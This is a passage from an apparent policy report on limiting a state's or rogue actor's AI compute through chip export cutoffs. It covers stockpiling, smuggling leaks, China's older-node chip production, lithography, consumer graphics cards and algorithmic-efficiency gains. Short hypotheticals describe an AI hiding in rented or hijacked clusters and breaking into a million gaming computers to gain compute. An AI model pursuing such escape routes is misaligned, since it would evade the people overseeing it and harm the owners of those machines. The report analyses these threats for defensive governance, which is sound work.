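The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that revenue would buy about 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The forecast may include sales lost for other reasons, such as slow licensing. Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule would slow the growth of China's computing power and speed up growth elsewhere.

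Rented chips are the easiest to cut off, since a provider can end a customer's access within hours. Until then, B can grow as fast as the rest of the world's compute, because the provider keeps buying new chips.

### Whether advanced chips are hard to stockpile

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that stockpiles would not be much of a problem. He proposes an agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if they followed safety rules. The threat of losing these imports works only if a country can't buy all the chips it needs in advance.

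Belfield argues that advanced chips are expensive and improve so quickly that older ones are out of date within months or years. A company has to keep buying new generations to stay competitive, so it would soon lose its lead if it were denied them.

This argument is convincing for a company that competes at the frontier. Everyone else's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a stockpile that matches a rival's total compute today would equal only 16% of that rival's total in two years. The argument is less convincing for an adversary that cares about total capacity and would keep running its old chips.

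By stockpiling, that adversary would give up the better chips it could have bought later. Because a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, a chip budget spent a year early buys 1/1.3, or 77%, as much. Spent two years early, it buys 59%. A company that could have waited would regret this loss, but an adversary that expected a cutoff would expect to get nothing by waiting. It could also use the stockpiled chips in the meantime.

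Buyers who can't get newer chips evidently don't treat Nvidia's H200 as obsolete, even though it is two generations behind the company's newest. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier.

Chip shortages may limit hoarding more than obsolescence does. When the United States first allowed H200 sales, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews. Because packaging and memory were so scarce, a hoarder would have had to outbid other customers, and a sudden large order would have been easy to notice.

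### Why warning encourages hoarding

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile compute beforehand, so that they still have unmonitored chips once it takes effect. The 30% yearly improvement gives a rough idea of when stockpiling would be worthwhile. If there is no chance of a cutoff, a buyer gets more compute by waiting a year. If the chance of a cutoff within the year is above 23%, buying now gives more on average, because it means giving up only 23% of the compute available by waiting, while a cutoff would leave a buyer who waited with nothing. The value of using the chips immediately lowers that threshold, and the cost of borrowing raises it.

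After the Netherlands announced restrictions in June 2023, Chinese firms rushed to buy lithography machines in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. Imports in November were up 1,050%, and another 32 machines arrived in January and February 2024. By the summer of 2024, as American, Japanese and Dutch officials worked on further restrictions, Chinese firms had already imported almost $26 billion worth of chipmaking equipment of all kinds that year, more than the previous record from 2021 (South China Morning Post's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record US$26 billion this year*).

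Some of those purchases would have happened anyway, because China was expanding its chip industry. The Dutch government also began requiring licenses for the NXT:1980i in September 2024, yet by the CTS count Chinese fabs bought almost as many in 2025 as in 2024. A weak restriction can therefore be worse than none for a time, because it warns buyers but still lets them buy.

Suppose the adversary in the running example learns of a cutoff a year in advance. Its computing power would normally grow from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents in that year. If it buys 50% more than usual, it reaches 3.25 million, or about 6.5% of the world's compute instead of 5%. A defender that has the choice should therefore prepare the cutoff in secret and impose it quickly, which is easier with a regulation than with a law like the MATCH Act.

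### The running example with a leak

Suppose the adversary starts with 1 million H100-equivalents, has no reserve and can't rent chips. In three separate cases, it receives nothing, 100,000 H100-equivalents (10% of its initial stock) or 300,000 (30%) each year. As before, each year 9% of its chips fail and everyone else's compute grows 2.5-fold.

| Yearly leak | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 3 years | Share after 1 year | Share after 3 years |
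|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 million | 0.75 million | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.01 million | 1.03 million | 2.1% | 0.34% |
| 30% | 1.21 million | 1.57 million | 2.5% | 0.53% |

A 10% leak roughly replaces the chips that fail, so the adversary's stock hardly changes. With a 30% leak, its stock grows by more than half in three years, but it would have reached 15.6 million chips without a cutoff. Even with this larger leak, the adversary has 90% less compute than it would otherwise have had.

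An adversary gains less computing power over time from a stockpile than from the same number of chips leaking in every year. If it had 300,000 H100-equivalents in storage and no more leaked in, it would have 0.98 million after three years, compared with 1.57 million if it received 300,000 every year.

The 30% case is close to what smuggling alone may have supplied to China. Based on Epoch AI's figures, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents were in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Smuggling at the estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 a year would add about 25% to that stock in a year. That rate was under partial controls, and a full cutoff would bring stricter enforcement but also raise the price smugglers could charge.

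The table may understate the adversary's share because it assumes a constant leak. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, about as fast as the world's stock grew. If the 30% leak also grew 2.5-fold a year, the adversary would have 3.6 million H100-equivalents after three years, or 1.2% of the total. Its share would then settle at about 1% instead of falling toward zero. Two years of data can't establish a trend, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to changes in the export controls. But a defender should watch whether the leak grows with the world's supply, since that matters more in the long run than the leak's size in the first year.

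Leaks raise the adversary's share more under a general halt, because no one else is adding chips. If others lose only 3% of their chips a year, as in the earlier comparison, and the adversary still obtains 300,000 H100-equivalents a year from secret production or other owners' stocks, its share would rise from 5% to a little over 10% in five years.

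## Adjusting for chips made with older technology

A state with its own fabs can keep making AI chips after a cutoff. Its chips will be slower than TSMC's newest and will use more electricity for the same work. In the model, they are part of the leak, L. For China, they probably now add more compute each year than smuggled chips do.

### How older machines print a 7 nm chip

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how close together a lithography machine can print lines:

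half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the fab's process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With k at 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nm, so the lines have to be at least 80 nm apart. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are only about 40 nm apart. An EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print them in one exposure. A fab with only DUV machines has to split the pattern:

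1. It exposes every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer.
2. It coats the wafer again and exposes the missing lines, shifted by 40 nm.
3. It etches these too, so that the hard layer holds lines 40 nm apart, and then transfers the whole pattern into the material below.

In a second method, the fab prints lines 80 nm apart, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, which halves the spacing without a second exposure that has to line up with the first. The fab still needs extra exposures to cut the lines into separate wires.

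A fab using DUV has to repeat coating, etching, cleaning and measuring to pattern a layer that EUV can pattern in one pass. A 5 nm wafer can have up to 14 EUV layers, according to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. If each of those layers took three DUV exposures (an illustrative number), the fab would need 42 exposures instead of 14, each with its own risk of misalignment.

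The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that one of Huawei's Ascend processors takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package. Similar chips at TSMC take about three months. Multiple exposure is probably only part of the reason, but the delay means SMIC's engineers wait longer to learn whether a change to the process has worked.

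This method does not always lead to low yield. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV and sold them in very large numbers. SMIC has less experience and worse access to tools. Its newest process, N+3, also packs transistors more densely than TSMC's first 7 nm process did. TrendForce (2025) relays a Taiwanese press report that N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process, but that its dependence on DUV probably hurts yield and makes it hard to match American chips on cost.

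### What an older node costs

The standard estimate of what a chip designer would pay TSMC at each node comes from *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report calculates how much of a fab's investment each wafer used up in 2020, then adds other costs and the foundry's profit. The method is still useful, though the prices are out of date.

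| Khan and Mann's estimates for 2020 | 16/12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Investment used up per wafer | $993 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and markup | $2,990 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $233 | $238 |

The last row compares chips with equal numbers of transistors. According to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, the model chip measures 610 square millimeters at 5 nm, has 90.7 billion transistors, and fits about 71 times on a wafer. At 16 nm, the same number of transistors needs about six times the area, so each wafer holds the equivalent of 12 chips ($3,984 per wafer / $331 per chip). But a 16 nm wafer is so much cheaper than a 7 nm wafer that the chip costs only 1.4 times as much as at 7 nm.

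Wafers made with older technology are cheap partly because their fabs have already written off most of the equipment. A state that had to build new 16 nm capacity would not get that discount. By Khan and Mann's figures, it would invest 79% as much per wafer as it would for 7 nm and get less than a third as many transistors.

Electricity is the larger added cost. Khan and Mann conclude that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall as state-of-the-art ones, mainly because they waste energy. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a brief based on the same work, Khan (2020) counts every node of 16 nm or smaller as state of the art, so the tenfold figure applies to chips from 28 nm and earlier nodes, not to SMIC's 7 nm chips.

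For a state that is several years behind, recent trends in Nvidia's products are a better guide. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues measured these trends from the mid-2000s through 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) doubled about every 3.3 years. Release prices doubled about every 5 years and power consumption about every 15 years.

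At these rates, a chip four years behind Nvidia's newest does about one seventh as much arithmetic (2^(4/1.43) ≈ 7). Because the older chip is also cheaper and draws less power, each operation costs about 4 times as much to buy and takes about 6 times as much energy, rather than 7 times as much of each. Its memory bandwidth is lower by a factor of only about 2.3. The lag therefore hurts most in training, which is heavy on arithmetic, and least in running models on long tasks, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

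A four-year lag is serious, but a chip that far behind can still be useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that developers have kept using earlier generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation.

### The case that older nodes are good enough

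*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that the performance penalty for using older chip technology is smaller than most people think. It divides an AI workload into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays. A newer manufacturing process mainly speeds up the first part. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes that part about 14.5 times faster on a chip of the same size, but the memory-limited part gains nothing if both chips have the same memory.

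For a typical language model, they take 64% of the work to be arithmetic, 26% memory and 10% delays, which a newer node makes about 2.6 times shorter. The total speedup is then:

1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only 1.45. The paper also describes a specialized 12 nm design that is expected to beat Nvidia's H100.

The result depends heavily on how the work is divided between arithmetic and memory. If arithmetic made up 90%, the gain from 12 nm to 3 nm would be about 6 times instead of 2.9. The model also assumes that the old chip has the same memory as the new one, and fast memory is what China lacks most. A designer with access to TSMC could also use the same specialized design on a newer node. Still, a state can recover some of the performance it loses to older technology through better design, so a defender who looked only at transistor density would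 overestimate the loss.

### How many wafers 100,000 H100-equivalents would take

Huawei's Ascend 950 is a convenient starting point for 7 nm chips. According to a report on Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, the chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each and does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Each die is therefore worth about 0.25 H100-equivalents. A 300 mm wafer fits about 143 dies of that size, after allowing for waste at the edge.

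No AI chips of this kind exist at 14 or 28 nm, so their performance has to be estimated by scaling. According to *Defying Moore*, a circuit made at 16 nm takes up 2.9 times the area of the same circuit at 7 nm and runs 1.7 times slower, so a die of the same size is about one fifth as powerful. SMIC's 14 nm process is roughly comparable to 16 nm. TSMC advertised about twice the density and 65% more speed for the step from 28 to 16 nm, so a 28 nm die would be less powerful than a 16 nm one by a further factor of 3.3.

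The remaining assumptions are:

- 40% of dies work at 7 nm (the insiders' figure for SMIC), 70% at 14 nm and 85% at 28 nm, since older processes are simpler;
- 80% of working dies survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes for an earlier Ascend;
- the data center's power grows in proportion to the energy each operation takes, starting from 100 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

The number of wafers is 100,000 / (143 × yield × 0.8 × H100-equivalents per die).

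| Node | H100-equivalents per die | Wafers | Finished two-die processors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.25 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 140–210 MW |
| 14 nm | 0.05 | 25,000 | 1 million | 300–740 MW |
| 28 nm | 0.015 | 69,000 | 3.3 million | 1,000–2,500 MW |

The power ranges are wide because it is unclear whether *Defying Moore* compares circuits at the same speed or each at its own top speed. The 28 nm row also relies on TSMC's claim that its 16 nm process used 70% less power than its 28 nm process.

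At Khan and Mann's prices, the 7 nm wafers would cost about $80 million and the 14 nm wafers about $100 million. The 28 nm wafers would cost about $200 million at an assumed $3,000 each. A state could afford any of these. The larger expense would be the equipment around the chips, since each of the 3.3 million processors at 28 nm would need memory, a circuit board, cooling and a network connection. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $0.7–1.7 billion a year, compared with about $70 million for H100s.

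One advantage of slower processors is that they need less memory bandwidth. A 14 nm processor with a tenth of an H100's speed needs only about a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, which ordinary graphics memory can supply. An adversary with plenty of old fabs and electricity but no HBM might therefore find 14 nm more attractive than it looks in the table.

The yield at 7 nm is the weakest assumption. If it were 20%, the adversary would need about 17,000 wafers. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by supposing that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone processors work. If defects are spread evenly, the yield for a larger die is 0.7^(area/137), which is 35% for the Ascend 950's dies but only 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies of its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. This is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller. Actual yields may be higher, because designers can rescue some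 defective dies by switching off the damaged parts.

### What SMIC and Huawei produce

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. If all of the 2026 capacity went to dies like the Ascend 950's, the calculation above would give about 8 million H100-equivalents a year, or 4 million at half the yield.

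Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* puts Huawei's 2026 output at up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 two-die processors. Epoch AI's higher estimate matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own expectations.

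SMIC has other customers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes competition for its advanced wafers among Huawei, phone chips and Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. But wafers are not what holds Huawei back most. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI names HBM as the main limit in 2026. Its estimate divides Huawei's production by source of memory:

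| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts a 950 as about 0.5 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.77, ChinaTalk's figure, so its total is slightly below Epoch AI's. About 370,000 of the H100-equivalents depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Without foreign memory, Huawei would have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but only 120,000 would have had HBM.

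Running a language model has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time, which requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. Huawei copes by selling the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory matters less, and saving its HBM for the 950DT.

Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 used stockpiled TSMC dies, which made China's own manufacturing look stronger than it was. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate of more than 2.9 million stockpiled dies. SMIC's ability to replace them is only now being tested.

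According to its specifications, the Ascend 950DT is slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's 2022 flagship and has about the same memory bandwidth. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, it offers less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but the same bandwidth per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trends imply similar ratios for a four-year lag.

The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its next system connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. However, distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much that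 slows them down.

### What this adds to the running example

Suppose the adversary that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents also has a chip industry like China's. The table adds that industry's yearly production to the model, with no smuggling or stockpile. As before, 9% of the adversary's chips fail each year. Under a selective cutoff, everyone else's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, everyone else has stopped production and loses 3% of their chips a year, while the adversary has refused to stop.

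| Adversary's yearly production | Share after 1 year, selective cutoff | Share after 3 years, selective cutoff | Share after 5 years, halt by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0.25% | 3.7% |
| 500,000 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 880,000 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 21% |

Under a selective cutoff, an adversary that makes chips with older technology still loses most of its share of the world's compute, because its production can't match the growth elsewhere. If chip production is halted and the adversary ignores the halt, the same modest production gives it a fifth of the world's compute in five years.

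Constant production is a fair assumption for the first few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Later production is more uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 if China expanded its memory production very fast. That would still be small next to Nvidia's output, but a year's production at that rate would approach the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. A defender worried about absolute capability, such as the ability to train a model above some dangerous size, can't rely on older nodes to hold a state back until 2030.

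### China's own lithography machines

Nearly all of this production runs on DUV machines that Chinese fabs bought from ASML. To expand after a full ban, or to replace machines that wear out, China would need its own. SMEE's machine is unconfirmed, but the *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a different one, an immersion DUV machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. It was designed for 28 nm, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nm with it through multiple exposure. A successful trial would be an important step, but a production machine has to align thousands of wafers a day to within a few nanometers, for months at a time.

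EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. A team that can copy a finished design and hire people who worked on it should be faster, though it also has to reproduce mirrors and light sources that ASML gets from specialist suppliers.

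Epoch AI more recently assessed that China's advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC's best process to remain at a 5 nm equivalent or larger, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process.

Huawei is also trying to fit more transistors into a given area without better lithography, by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. Large AI chips are harder to make this way, because both layers have to work and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to release a folded version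 of its Ascend AI chip until 2030.

Most of the machines that bond the layers together come from European, American and Japanese companies, and American export controls don't cover them. A defender who wanted to keep a state at its present density would have to control these machines as well as lithography.

### Graphics cards and ordinary processors

Consumer graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 330 trillion 8-bit operations per second in the mode best suited to training, according to Nvidia's specifications. That is one sixth of an H100's speed. Six RTX 4090s cost about $9,600 at the launch price of $1,599 each, much less than one H100, but they draw 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

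The cards' weaknesses are memory and connections. As Del Sozzo and colleagues note, desktop cards use cheaper, slower memory than HBM. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so holding a model with 1 terabyte of weights would take at least 42 cards. The cards also lack the fast direct links that let H100s work as one machine. In a single building, an adversary can partly make up for this with good networking and software. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take 600,000 cards, which alone would draw about 270 megawatts.

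Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, according to Epoch AI. A cutoff that blocked data-center chips but allowed these cards would let a state buy abroad the equivalent of half of what Huawei makes domestically. Ansari observes that export controls alone provide no way to detect a buyer who combines many weaker chips.

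TSMC also makes the chips for Nvidia's current graphics cards, so stopping its deliveries would stop the supply of new cards too. That would leave the cards already in shops, offices and homes, which nobody keeps a register of.

If an AI broke into a million gaming computers that averaged a twentieth of an H100's speed (an invented figure), it would nominally have 50,000 H100-equivalents. It could use them to run small models that fit on one card, but the internet is far too slow for a large model split across homes. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to neighboring chips, about 70,000 times as much as a home connection that uploads 50 megabits (about 6 megabytes) per second.

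Ordinary processors (CPUs) are even worse. In 2020 Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs, and calculated that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law. Intel has since added circuits for AI arithmetic to its server processors, so the gap is smaller for the newest ones. But if H100s were 100 times as efficient as CPUs, doing the work of 100,000 H100s on CPUs would take about 10 gigawatts. An adversary could run a small model on CPUs or keep copies of its weights on them, but it could not train a leading model that way.

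### Which adversaries can accept the penalty

A state can supply the extra power that older chips need. Running a year's production of 880,000 H100-equivalents at 7 nm would take roughly 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts, compared with about 0.9 for H100s, and China can easily generate the difference. The main constraints on such a state are time and memory supply, so a defender who wants to slow it down should focus on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before processor wafers.

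A reckless developer has no fab, so the chips it can get depend on where it is. One in China could buy Ascend chips with the government's consent. One in the United States could try to buy used chips or workstation cards, but a large purchase would be conspicuous and a court order could cover it. A developer could in principle commission its own 14 nm chip. *Defying Moore* puts a typical design project at about 18 months, and the developer would then need a foundry willing to make the chip, which the government could also instruct.

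An AI hidden in rented or hijacked clusters can't make its own chips, even with older technology such as 28 nm. It benefits from that technology only if someone else uses it to make chips and sells or rents them to the AI. Huawei currently sells most of its Ascend chips inside China, where demand exceeds supply. If that changed and Ascends became common in data centers elsewhere, a hidden AI could gain access to new chips, and orders to TSMC or Nvidia couldn't stop the supply.

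## Adjusting for more efficient algorithms

The running example has so far measured computing power only in chips, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. So an adversary that never receives another chip can still train better models each year and run more copies of them.

### How a fixed stock becomes more capable

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea in terms of training: if a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computation, the developer in effect has three times as many chips. With the day of the cutoff as the reference date:

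E = C × a^t

- C is the adversary's physical compute after t years.
- a is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year.
- E is its effective compute, in H100-equivalents running the algorithms of the cutoff day.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an adversary that keeps 1 million H100-equivalents working has the effective computing power of 3 million after one year and 9 million after two. A 90-day training run after two years would still perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but it would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the cutoff. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the 9 million would fall only to 7.5 million.

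Running a model also takes less compute as algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. Because that figure rests on the prices of a few open models over a short period, the paper averages it with three estimates from training and uses about 2.5. At that rate, a stock of chips that could run 2 million copies of a model on the day of the cutoff could run 5 million copies of an equally good model a year later.

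*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much algorithmic progress improves AI capability. It combines the results of 38 tests into one score for each of 179 models. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed. The first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A developer with fixed training compute would therefore need about three and a half years to get from the first score to the second, compared with about two at the actual pace. The paper's range for the gain from algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same improvement could take anywhere from two years to ten.

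### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as exponential growth in N and D, and estimated the growth rates that best fit the data. Because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, those rates also give the growth in effective compute. It doubled every 8.4 months, or grew about 2.7-fold a year.

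That estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead. Among models built with the same data and methods, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The slope of that line, k, shows how much capability extra compute buys. Any further improvement in frontier models, Δb, they attribute to better algorithms. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score is then:

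e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, the measure of how much capability extra compute adds, which could be estimated from only twelve models, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The LLaMA 2 models imply a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency of 4×, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20×. The less capability extra compute adds, the more of the progress must come from algorithms, so a small error in k changes the result a great deal.

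MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a dozen capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
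|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, one author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

The slopes behind the last row run from about 2× to 30,000× a year, so no single estimate is very reliable. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on a few models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. The author removed two of them, which lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The two disagreed more about the method than about the rate. When they forecast the next year for one capability level, the author expected a 20-fold reduction and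 the critic about 13-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, cites three independent estimates of 3× to 4× a year. One is from the pre-training study, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the prices of open models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Data, scale and the limits of these estimates

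Better training data probably explains part of the measured gain. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. An adversary could do the same if it had a stronger model to learn from.

Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. The switch to the transformer accounts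 for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and data.

If this is right, developers gained much of their efficiency by using the same few inventions in ever larger training runs. An adversary with a fixed stock of chips can't keep enlarging its runs, so it would improve more slowly than the historical estimates suggest. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers extrapolated from small experiments across at least five orders of magnitude.

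*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute matters most at the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient. The compute needed to reach modest capabilities, however, fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

### Why the fastest estimate does not apply at the frontier

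A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, and it can train on the outputs of existing models, a method called distillation. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the model it is copying.

Ho and colleagues' average value of k, 0.168, implies that a 60-fold yearly efficiency gain would raise a fixed-budget developer's capability score by 0.69 points a year (0.168 × ln 60). Frontier developers gained only about 0.55 points a year, even though their training runs were also growing. The 60× figure therefore can't describe the frontier unless k is much smaller than Ho and colleagues estimated.

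Still, the faster rate may apply to much of what a cut-off adversary does, because a selective cutoff puts it behind the leaders and it can then copy what they have done. Its progress would slow as it approached them, and if they stopped training stronger models, it would soon have nothing left to copy.

### Why efficiency also helps defenders

An algorithmic improvement known to everyone multiplies everyone's effective compute. After two years of a perfect selective cutoff, the rest of the world has about 119 H100-equivalents for each one the adversary has. If both sides become nine times as efficient, that ratio stays the same.

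In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of the same improvement in compute efficiency. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to data.

As algorithms become more efficient, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect). The largest developers usually discover a new capability first, and by the time smaller ones can afford it, the leaders have advanced further.

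Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, so the two effects they describe reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. An adversary that can't buy new chips benefits only from the better algorithms, so both effects are weaker for it.

Defenders could use their lead to find software flaws with a stronger model and repair them before a weaker model can exploit them. Even if models stopped improving, defenders with more chips could run more copies. But this advantage depends on several conditions:

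- Stronger models have to keep giving an advantage. In tasks where performance reaches a ceiling, latecomers catch up.
- The adversary must not have much better algorithms than everyone else. Leading developers now publish little about their methods, which helps defenders unless the adversary is one of those developers.
- The adversary must not obtain the leaders' models. It could steal the weights, or download them if a developer releases them, and skip the training altogether.

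*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the adversary's algorithms were ten times as efficient as everyone else's, its 0.8% of the world's chips would give it about 8% of effective compute, a larger share than it had before the cutoff.

### When a capability is dangerous at a fixed level

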